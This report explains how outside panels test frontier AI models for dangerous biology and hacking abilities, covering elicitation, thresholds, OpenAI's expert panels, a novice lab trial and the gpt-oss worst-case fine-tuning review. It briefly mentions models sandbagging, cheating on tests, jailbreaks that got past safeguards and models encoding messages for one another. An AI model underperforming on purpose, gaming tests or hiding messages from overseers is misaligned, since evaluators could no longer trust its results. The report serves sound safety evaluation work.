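# External testing of frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities: who tests, with what access and time, and how far the findings bind developers

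## What external capability testing is and what a result can show

In external capability testing, people outside the company that built an AI model examine it to find out whether it can do dangerous things, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computers. The testers may be individual scientists, non-profit groups, specialist firms or government institutes, and any such group counts as an external panel. Most of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and much of it takes place in the weeks before release. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4 in 2023. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has been building a testing team since November 2023.

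A panel checks capability claims, which are a developer's public statements that a model can or cannot do something dangerous, or that it is above or below a defined level. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not "rule out" critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By September 1, OpenAI had stated in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model does have this ability, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, with nobody guiding each step. The August statement reported only that OpenAI had failed to show the model was below the critical level, while the September statement was based on what testers had watched it do.

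### From a test score to a threshold

Such claims have consequences because of the developer's safety framework, a published policy on severe risks. The framework sets capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger protections. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for each area it tracks, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High when it can give "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. OpenAI must then have robust safeguards against misuse before release, such as refusal training, filters and monitors. A model reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making one without human help. In that case OpenAI's policy is to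 halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets its lower biology threshold at nearly the same level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines this threshold as significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making and deploying weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry but declines to commit to alone. Google DeepMind (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and in April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

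Developers use proxies to test whether a model has reached a biology threshold, because a direct test would mean letting a novice try to make a weapon. OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets in advance the score on each that would suggest the model may have reached the threshold. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, which can call for deeper study, including outside evaluation. The group weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects. OpenAI usually summarises the tests in the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model. Its public claims about the threshold therefore depend on several judgements as well as the scores, and an outsider can dispute any of those judgements.

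### Why a developer's own test may come out too low

A biology task might give a model the notes from a failed virology experiment and ask it to identify what went wrong, with answers graded against a virologist's marking scheme. OpenAI's biology tests cover laboratory troubleshooting of this general kind.

Suppose the developer asks the question once, in an ordinary chat window, of the version it plans to sell. The model refuses to answer and scores zero, which measures its refusal training. The developer then tries a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. This version gives a relevant but vague answer. Next the developer adds a harness, the software around a model that supplies tools, memory, retries and instructions, so that the model can search the literature and check its own draft. The developer also raises the token budget, the amount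 of text the model may read and write in one attempt. With the harness and the larger budget, the same helpful-only model finds the error, though nothing inside it has changed.

Elicitation is this work of drawing out a model's best performance. Under-elicitation is testing that makes the model look less capable than it is. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists further techniques, including generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of a model criticise one another. It cites research in which the gains from elicitation matched those from five to twenty times more training compute. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR found differences in elicitation changed results much more than differences between model versions did, for some tasks in which models act as agents.

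Good elicitation takes money, skill and time, which are all scarce before a launch. Developers also have an incentive to accept a low score, because it spares them cost and delay. OpenAI names "self-confirmation" as a danger that outside assessors guard against. METR's comparison of company safety policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, at one point listed twelve companies with provisions on accountability but only seven with provisions on elicitation.

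When testing a model, OpenAI tries to match the high end of what a realistic attacker could get from it. This includes extra training if the company intends to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), because anyone could then modify them. OpenAI still treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because users keep inventing better tools and prompts after the test. A model might also hold back deliberately, which is called sandbagging. To deal with this, OpenAI's framework offers either an elicitation method that overcomes the behaviour or a cautious upper estimate in place of the measured score.

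Elicitation can also push a score too high. If testers tune their prompts on the same failed experiment they later use for scoring, they have fitted the prompt to the question. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the standard precaution of tuning on one set of tasks and scoring on another. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, also warns evaluators about this overfitting. The Network consists of nine countries and the European Union, and works on shared testing methods.

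### Ability and safeguards are separate questions

Testing whether a model can solve the virology task does not show whether a member of the public could get the solution out of the product. That needs a different test, in which the tester leaves the filters on and tries to get round them with disguised or indirect requests. Such an attack on safeguards is usually called red teaming, and a successful trick is called a jailbreak. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, describes the two tests as stages. Companies first ask whether the model crosses a threshold and, if it does, whether the protections are good enough.

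OpenAI's figures for Astra include both sorts of result. The capability result is a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The safeguard result is that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers can't infer from the refusal rate that Astra lacks the skill, or from the ExploitBench score how easily a criminal could use it.

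Testers who receive only the finished product have trouble telling whether a model refused a task or was unable to do it, because either can end in a failed task. AISI therefore asks for a helpful-only version alongside the public one, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and the means to train the model further. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* also advises testing both the underlying model and the full system.

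Neither test measures uplift, which is how much better a person does with the model than without it. Researchers need human participants and a control group to measure that. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes a design for biology in which one group gets the model, the other gets only web search, and both attempt steps of the same laboratory protocol.

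### Who tests, and in what form

In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI divides its external assessments into three forms. In an independent evaluation, an outside team tests the model with its own methods and reaches its own conclusion. In a methodology review, outsiders examine the developer's tests and reasoning without repeating the tests, which suits experiments too large for anyone outside a major laboratory to run. In expert probing, specialists try realistic tasks in their field and record their judgements in structured surveys, as biologists did for GPT-5.

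Six organisations do much of this work:

- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies how far models can carry out long tasks, including AI research, on their own.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, that is, a model covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend.
- SecureBio works on biological risks and maintains the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on laboratory virology.
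- Irregular is a security firm that tests offensive hacking ability.
- The UK AI Security Institute, which bore the name AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models for the British government in areas that include chemical, biological and cyber misuse.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. It evaluates models and drafts guidance such as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

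None of them certifies a model as safe. AISI has stated outright that the science is too young for that.

### What successes and failures prove

One verified success proves that a model can do a task, even if it later fails at it. If a model finds the fault in the virology notes, for example, testers need to confirm that it neither guessed nor had seen the answer before. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the ExploitBench problems in training, so it built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* also describes models cheating by exploiting faults in the test to score well. Even a verified success proves only that the model can do the task tested, so it takes a separate argument to show that a model that can diagnose failed experiments can also help novices make weapons.

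Failures prove much less. Suppose a model has a fixed chance p of succeeding at each attempt, independently of the others. The chance of n failures in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest success rate that the failures leave open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 attempts the result is 0.139, so a panel that sees no successes in 20 can exclude only success rates above about 14%. If the true rate is 2%, the panel has a 67% chance of seeing no success in 20 attempts, but an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of seeing at least one in 100.

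| Attempts | Highest success rate still possible if all fail (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 33% |
| 50 | 6% | 64% |
| 100 | 3% | 87% |
| 300 | 1% | 99.8% |

How worrying a 2% success rate is depends on the threat. A hacker can run an attack program a hundred times and see at once which runs worked, but a novice with a hundred diagnoses of a failed experiment, two of them right, has no easy way to identify those two. Averages are a poor guide to the hacker's case. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues more generally that large samples are useful for measuring average performance, but that the limit of what a model can do appears in its best case, when it has the resources to work around incidental failures.

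More attempts narrow the range of plausible success rates only for the setup under test, and they don't correct for under-elicitation. Suppose the virology task requires a literature search and the harness has no search tool. A thousand failures would put the success rate below 0.3%, but only for the model without search. *Frontier Lag* argues more generally that a capability claim that leaves out how the testers elicited the performance is really a claim about a testing configuration. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, an international research agenda, similarly treats the worst harmful behaviour found in an assessment as only a lower bound on the worst possible.

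The hardest capability claim to support is therefore that a model cannot do something. A developer can make this claim credible by showing that the model fell well short even with strong elicitation. Giving partial marks, as AISI recommends, also helps because testers can see whether the model failed at the first step or the last. The Frontier Model Forum tells reviewers to look for reasoning errors, including treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence.

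### Why inside and outside estimates differ

Two competent teams can test a model under the same public name and report different abilities. They may have tested different checkpoints (versions saved at different points in training), and the outside team often gets an early one. One team may have tested with safeguards on and the other with them off. Their harnesses or token budgets may differ, so that one team's model could search and revise for hours while the other's had to answer at once. The tasks may differ in difficulty or in how closely they resemble the real threat. The teams may also score results differently. One virologist might give half marks for naming the faulty step while another gives none unless the answer also identifies the cause, and one team might exclude successes achieved by cheating while the other counts them.

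Some of these differences are deliberate. The International Network advises evaluators to score all models the same way but to let prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find out what each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may fail with another.

When external evaluators and a developer disagree about a model's capabilities, the result is more informative if the external estimate is higher. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time. A lower external estimate may therefore reflect only weaker elicitation, so it gives the developer's figure little support. A higher one, if it holds up after checks for cheating and lenient marking, is strong evidence that the developer under-elicited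 the model.

Readers of system cards can seldom tell which of these causes applies. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed of that spring. All three were weak on listing elicitation conditions. NIST complains more broadly that many AI evaluations lack a precise statement of what they measured.

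### Four degrees of binding

A finding can be correct and still change nothing. Its hold on the developer comes in four degrees:

1. **Wording.** The developer changes what it claims, for instance from "cannot" to "we found no evidence that it can".
2. **Threshold.** The developer changes its decision on whether the model has crossed a capability threshold.
3. **Safeguards or release.** The developer adds protections, restricts access, or delays or cancels the launch.
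4. **Legal force.** A law or a regulator obliges the developer to act on the finding.

Astra went through the first three degrees in under four weeks. The wording changed from "cannot rule out" to "meets", the model became the first that OpenAI placed at Critical, and OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI acted on internal evaluations and expert assessments, so the case illustrates the degrees but doesn't show that an outside panel can bring them about. OpenAI's framework leaves open whether one can. Under the framework, the company works with third-party evaluators if it decides a release warrants deeper testing, and then "when available and feasible". In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would revise the framework.

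The degrees need not occur in order. For example, a developer can tighten its filters after a panel's report without changing the claim or the threshold decision. A legal duty to test does not by itself give the findings legal force. If the law requires only an evaluation, the developer can commission one, publish the result and release the model unchanged.

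## The expert panels OpenAI recruited, from GPT-4 to GPT-5

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, the month the model finished training. More than 50 people took part, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Some worked on chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk or cybersecurity, and others on law, education, healthcare, economics, disinformation or fairness. OpenAI picked fields where earlier models had caused trouble or where user interest was growing.

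The experts saw several versions of GPT-4. OpenAI had trained GPT-4-early to follow instructions but had given it few safeguards. Later versions, made in the lead-up to the release, had unfinished safeguards. The experts struggled to get useful behaviour out of the base model, which had only learned to predict text, so OpenAI based its analysis on GPT-4-early and the launch version.

OpenAI started with a guess about where the worst risks lay, had the experts test those areas, added protections and repeated the process. GPT-4-early, the version without those protections, could help someone plan an attack or find websites selling illegal goods. OpenAI judged that it was not vastly better than earlier models at cybersecurity, though it could make some steps of a cyberattack cheaper. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluations team later became METR, separately tested whether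 GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without help. Its preliminary conclusion was that GPT-4 probably could not do this yet.

OpenAI then trained the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice and built new classifiers (programs that sort text by type) to detect misuse. *GPT-4 Technical Report* credits the experts with identifying risks that led to safety research and more testing, but it doesn't trace particular changes to particular findings. The panel had some influence on safeguards, but outsiders can't tell how much. It didn't influence any threshold decision, because OpenAI had not yet published any capability thresholds.

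### How OpenAI designs a panel

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure that grew out of this work. It starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause what harm to whom, and how. OpenAI's staff set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results and know what the model is likely to be good at. They then choose testers with the relevant expertise. Testing GPT-4 required natural scientists and security specialists, while testing the image generator DALL-E 3 required people who understood misinformation and bias. Outside testers can add or remove priorities once they start, but by then the developer has decided most of what they will examine.

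The next choice is which version of the model the experts get. Each has a drawback:

| Version | What experts can learn from it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, no safeguards | Early signs of new abilities | Harder to use and less helpful, so it can understate ability |
| Unreleased, some safeguards in the model | Whether the model refuses, and what later training has added | Differs from the finished product in safety |
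| Unreleased, safeguards in the model and product | Whether the surrounding filters hold | May lack policy enforcement and the response to detected misuse |
| Released product | How the whole system behaves for real users | The public already has it |

The drawback in the first row matters most for a capability claim. A model without safeguards can also lack the training that makes it useful, as GPT-4's testers discovered with the base model. A helpful-only model avoids this problem because it has that training. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that thorough elicitation might need deeper access than their table covers, but they consider the listed versions enough for judging the risks of a release.

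OpenAI then chooses the interface experts will use to test the model. An API lets them send large numbers of prompts automatically, while the ordinary product shows them what a customer would see. OpenAI has also used a platform that displays several answers side by side and gives experts set questions to answer. The instructions describe the model, its known limits, its safeguards and the priority areas for testing. For exploratory work, the instructions are often loose so that experts can follow their own ideas.

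Experts usually report in a fixed format: the prompt and the answer (or the whole conversation), the type of risk, a severity rating, and how they arrived at it. OpenAI's staff check each example against company policy. If no policy covers it, they decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave.

The last step is to turn the findings into tests that OpenAI can easily repeat on later models. For DALL-E 3, staff had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the experts' own. A classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 refused or properly rewrote the bad ones. Experts testing GPT-4 found that it could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as ordinary characters. OpenAI then tested whether one model could encrypt or compress a message for another to read. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and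 AI* (2024) explains that the company used the same general approach for its o1 models, which experts were asked to test in areas including jailbreaks, attack planning, natural science and AI research.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limits of red teaming. Its findings become outdated as the model changes. The work is expensive, and it can harm testers, who have to read vile material and think like attackers. Early access may give an expert an unfair advantage in research or business. As models improve, judging their answers takes more knowledge. Ahmad and colleagues also write that red teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and some way to hold developers accountable for the risks it uncovers, but the procedure itself provides neither.

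### The biology panels for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5

By 2025 OpenAI was running expert probing separately from red teaming. For both ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it had biology specialists probe a helpful-only model. The specialists wrote their own scenarios and followed them from beginning to end. They scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice, and noted where it gave concrete help with a step and where it only summarised.

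ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks with many steps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI invited seven experts with backgrounds in biosafety and biosecurity, who each spent three to five hours with the model, or 21 to 35 hours in total. In its own threat analysis, OpenAI concluded that an attacker would have to keep using the model for weeks or months. The panel could sample the help an attacker would get, but had no time to see how that help accumulates or where it fails.

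The experts rated the model close to a specialist at answering questions. It did worse on tasks that required using software or taking a series of actions, partly because of incomplete answers and technical glitches. Its average success score was about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10.

OpenAI published no spread for that score, which makes it hard to interpret. If each expert had given one overall score, an average of 7.7 could come from seven people who all chose 7 or 8, or from five who chose 10 and two who chose 2. In the second case, the two low scorers might have tried harder scenarios or noticed errors that the others missed. The score also measures only how well the model did on the tasks when an expert used it. The card gives only a verbal summary of how the model's help to experts compares with its help to novices, which is the comparison that bears on the threshold.

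That summary is more informative than the number. The experts thought the model would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, because they already have laboratory experience and judgement. It could cut days of reading to minutes. An undergraduate with some biology would still need practical skills, and the experts worried most about a resourceful, persistent novice. They also found wrong details that could set someone with moderate experience back by months and cost them thousands of dollars.

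Two organisations examined ChatGPT Agent alongside the seven experts. Specialists from Signature Science, a firm that does national security work in the life sciences, tested whether the model could help design new biological threats. They rated none of their sessions as Critical and found that the model gave no significant help beyond existing resources. Eight members of SecureBio's AI team tested a helpful-only version and found it about as good as OpenAI's earlier o3 model, except on tasks that depended on finding and combining many sources. On ten questions of that kind, chosen because o3 usually failed them, the agent got four right, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

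During SecureBio's testing, the agent also apparently changed and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning, instead of carrying out long chains of searches and calculations as it had before. It scored below o3 on the two test sets affected. The seven experts may have had the same problem. An outside panel working through a product interface has little control over such changes.

### How the ratings entered the High decision

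OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that earlier models had been on the cusp of High, this one was somewhat better, and small improvements can together cross a threshold even if none looks important alone. OpenAI made the same precautionary decision for GPT-5 the following month.

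The seven experts supplied one of seven lines of evidence, none of which settled whether the agent had crossed the threshold. On a test of fixing faulty laboratory protocols, the agent scored below the median of 19 scientists with PhDs. On questions about unwritten laboratory know-how, it scored above the 80th percentile of PhD experts but below the experts' consensus score. OpenAI didn't say what expert rating would have put the agent over the threshold or kept it below. The panel's views were consistent with the decision, but there is no way to tell whether a panel average of 5 would have changed it.

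Outside experts had a clearer effect on what OpenAI protected against. The High threshold concerns novices, but experts working with OpenAI on its threat model also identified a danger that the model could directly help other experts with known threats. OpenAI added protections for that case too before launch.

Sixteen people with biosafety-relevant PhDs also red-teamed the safeguards, trying to get forbidden material out of a pre-release version. They sent in 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal risk limits. OpenAI either fixed the weakness or decided after review that the content was allowed. A company can act more directly on a jailbreak, which is a specific flaw to repair, than on a capability rating, whose implications it has to decide for itself. OpenAI has continued this work, and its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) again mentions red teaming aimed at advanced biology.

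### Can an expert judge what would help a novice?

An expert who gets a partly wrong answer notices the mistake and asks a better question, while a novice may follow the same answer for a month. An expert can also forget how hard the basics are, and so overrate a model that explains everything except simple techniques, such as how to hold a pipette. The size of these errors isn't obvious in advance, so the experts' ratings need checking against actual novices.

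OpenAI has tested novices itself, but only on written questions. For its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it randomly assigned experts and novices to answer using the internet, GPT-4o, or a research version trained not to refuse. For ChatGPT Agent, it gave two one-hour quizzes on dangerous biological agents to people without a biosafety background, many of them contractors trained in other sciences or engineering. Each person used ChatGPT Agent for one quiz and ordinary search for the other. The average score was 44.7% without ChatGPT Agent and 50.5% with it on one quiz, and 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it on the other. Both differences are within the margin of error.

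OpenAI designed this study to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a modest one. The participants also used the product with its safeguards on, so their scores can't confirm or refute the ratings seven experts gave a helpful-only model.

A better check came from a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran in a real laboratory for the non-profit Active Site and reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked, which is close to the baseline of 2021 tools in OpenAI's definition of High. The other group could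 also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without safety classifiers. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. In a companion survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters (people with strong records at prediction) to forecast the results.

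| Completed the core tasks | Internet only | With AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Assumed by the researchers when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Observed | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecast was much further off for the group with AI. The predicted success rate of 12% for the internet group meant about nine completions, and there were five, a difference that could be chance. The predicted rate of 27% for the AI group meant about 21 completions, and there were four. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that the results surprised many experts who had expected a larger effect.

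The trial had only nine completions in all, too few to reveal much about the size of the effect or to show that the models were useless to novices. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.25 that forecasters had expected. The trial does rule out their forecast that more than a quarter of AI-assisted novices would complete the core tasks.

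Hong and colleagues also found signs of a modest benefit. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the others reached all but one of them. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier. In an analysis they had not planned beforehand, they combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

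In early 2025, by contrast, o3 beat 94% of virology experts on benchmark questions about troubleshooting in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's researchers (METR, 2026). Novices with access to o3 still mostly failed in the trial. Hong and colleagues suggest this is partly because experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, and a novice might not know to ask them. The models also often suggested the wrong materials for one of the core tasks. Participants with AI submitted their first requests for supplies sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

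These results can be compared only indirectly with the judgement of OpenAI's panel, since the forecasters weren't the panel members and ChatGPT Agent was not among the models Hong and colleagues list. Still, the panel's verbal judgement holds up rather well. The seven experts had expected an inexperienced user to lack practical skills and lose time to wrong details, which is much of what happened in the trial. The 7.7 was misleading, at least for anyone who took it as a measure of novice uplift. Experts seem much better at predicting where a novice will get stuck than at estimating how many novices will succeed.

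The trial does not set an upper limit on risk either. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and developers have released much stronger models since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. In other ways, the work was easier than a real attempt, because participants received a stocked laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project. Two funders, one of them the Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but neither had authority over the design.

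Stronger models also make the expert's job harder. SecureBio has tested an unreleased model that outscored every human specialist on its Virology Capabilities Test. When an expert disagrees with such a model, evaluators can no longer safely assume that the expert is right. Testing what novices can do in the laboratory avoids part of this difficulty, because whether a sample passes a laboratory check doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the model's advice. But Hong and colleagues spent eight weeks in the laboratory on their novice study and published it six months later. A panel of seven experts can report within days, which is probably why developers keep using panels.

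### Who was missing, and what experts can't publish

Most of GPT-4's testers had ties to English-speaking Western countries and tended to have advanced degrees or industry experience. *GPT-4 Technical Report* acknowledges that this probably affected which risks they looked for and how they interpreted what they found. In 2023, OpenAI tried to broaden its pool with an open call for a Red Teaming Network, inviting applicants from around the world and seeking people fluent in more than one language. Members might give as little as five hours a year. OpenAI did not disclose the countries or languages of its seven biology experts in 2025, so readers can't tell whether anyone tried the dangerous tasks in a language such as Russian or Arabic.

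Neither the open call nor the description of the seven experts mentions security clearance. Some of the best evidence on why weapons programmes succeed or fail is classified, and scientists who know it can't enter it into a company's chatbot. Signature Science's national security background may have partly addressed this limitation. Government institutes are better placed to address the rest because they can bring in cleared staff.

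An effective expert panel also produces dangerous material. The experts' conversations with a helpful-only model may contain the help that safeguards are meant to block, and a description of a working jailbreak can teach others to use it. Ahmad and colleagues recommend tight control of information and access, and careful disclosure. OpenAI therefore publishes a summary that leaves out details that could help attackers, and keeps those details in an internal report. Members of the Red Teaming Network work under non-disclosure agreements, which can last indefinitely.

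The secrecy is reasonable, but it hides weak work as well as dangerous knowledge. An outside biologist can't check whether the seven experts chose hard scenarios, or whether two of them disagreed with the rest. OpenAI could publish more, such as the seven experts' scores for both expert and novice uplift, without revealing any biology.

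## The outside review of OpenAI's worst-case tests on gpt-oss

In summer 2025, OpenAI asked three outside parties to check its own experiments on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models it was about to release. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, run it on their own computers and train it further. The developer can't watch for misuse, add a filter later or take the model back.

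### Why OpenAI tested a version it would never release

Developers of open-weight models had often judged possible harm by how reliably the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) of OpenAI argue in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this tests the wrong version, because a determined attacker can train the refusals away and teach the model more about a dangerous subject. OpenAI therefore had to support the claim that no version a realistic attacker could make would reach its High threshold.

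That claim depends on who counts as a realistic attacker. Wallace and colleagues assumed someone with skill in machine learning, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They took the attacker's role themselves, using OpenAI's training tools to remove the model's refusals and try to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area OpenAI tracks, because they considered the model far from the High capability level in that area.

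They also asked whether gpt-oss would help attackers more than existing open models did. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because it could do little about misuse after release.

### Results in biology and hacking

Biology was the model's strongest area. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and the paper by Wallace and colleagues together give these comparisons with human experts:

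| Biology test | Expert score | Retrained gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions on creating a threat | About 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | 40% (average) | Above |
| Unwritten laboratory know-how, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile) | Above |
| ProtocolQA: fixing errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median) | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench: fixing errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

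The released version was the wrong one to test because it refused every long written question and so scored zero, while the retrained version beat the experts on them.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the retrained model with o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below High. The retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on laboratory know-how and lower on the other internal biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, the two were about equal on average. OpenAI therefore argued that an attacker could bring gpt-oss roughly up to o3's level, which was not High. That level was probably only just below High, because OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release. OpenAI did so as a precaution, and SecureBio had found ChatGPT Agent about as good as o3 except at finding and combining many sources.

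Among open models, retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable in biology, but on most tests another model came close. It scored three to five points above DeepSeek's R1-0528 on SecureBio's tests. Two stronger Chinese models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, came out during the study and narrowed the gap. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained any of these competitors, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them. They concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological risk from open models but would not increase it significantly.

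The special training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The retrained model scored three points below o3 on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which contestants break into prepared software to find a hidden piece of text. No model completed an attack in any of five simulated networks without hints. Repeated attempts helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching a private copy of software for flaws, but would risk detection on a live system.

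The hacking study compared gpt-oss only with o3, so it did not show whether gpt-oss was ahead of other open models. Figures NIST published later suggest it was. In tests by CAISI, gpt-oss scored 49.5 on the hacking benchmark Cybench, compared with 35.5 for R1-0528. On CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications, gpt-oss scored 42.2 and R1-0528 scored 36.0.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the internal results and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach the High level in either area. OpenAI published the weights on August 5, 2025.

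### Who reviewed the work, and what they saw

OpenAI later explained that it chose a methodology review because few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure and expertise for worst-case experiments on this scale. This is a good reason to leave the training to the developer, but outsiders can still test the resulting model independently. SecureBio, which was also a reviewer, did some of this testing.

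The other two reviewers were METR and Daniel Kang, a researcher who has published work on AI agents that exploit real software flaws. OpenAI gave the reviewers an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and methods, and a one-hour question session with the paper's authors. The test transcripts they saw came from o4-mini, another OpenAI model that the company had retrained as a trial, so they had to judge the method from its results on that model. OpenAI took their comments into account when it ran the gpt-oss experiments.

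OpenAI describes the process as "multi-week" without saying how many weeks. The firmest time limit in METR's 2025 account of the review applied to the recommendations, each of which OpenAI had to be able to carry out in 14 business days with data it could obtain. Each recommendation also had to be relevant to catastrophic risk and concern better elicitation or additional tests. An earlier version of the rules had also let reviewers suggest protections.

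METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights, which was outside its remit. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider attackers with more resources than the paper assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the improved weights, which others could develop further.

### What OpenAI adopted and what it refused

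The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent. METR made 17 of the 22 and marked six as urgent. (These counts can't all be right as they stand, because they leave the other two reviewers with five recommendations, six of them urgent. Someone may have split or merged items.)

Several of METR's recommendations concerned ProtocolQA. The older o3 had beaten the experts on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a model's score there could decide whether OpenAI called it High. METR asked OpenAI to check the test's reliability and train on more similar material. OpenAI fixed faults that had inflated scores on an earlier version and reran all the models. It also added training data on faulty protocols and built TroubleshootingBench, whose questions aren't available online. The retrained model still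 fell short of the experts on both tests. Its failure on ProtocolQA was now better evidence of a real limit, because the model had practised that kind of task.

OpenAI also adopted requests to report refusals separately from other failures, to show how scores rise with more attempts, and to explain how it had calculated the expert scores. The explanations still differ for ProtocolQA. The model card describes 54% as the experts' consensus score, while Wallace and colleagues describe the same figure as the 80th percentile of individual experts.

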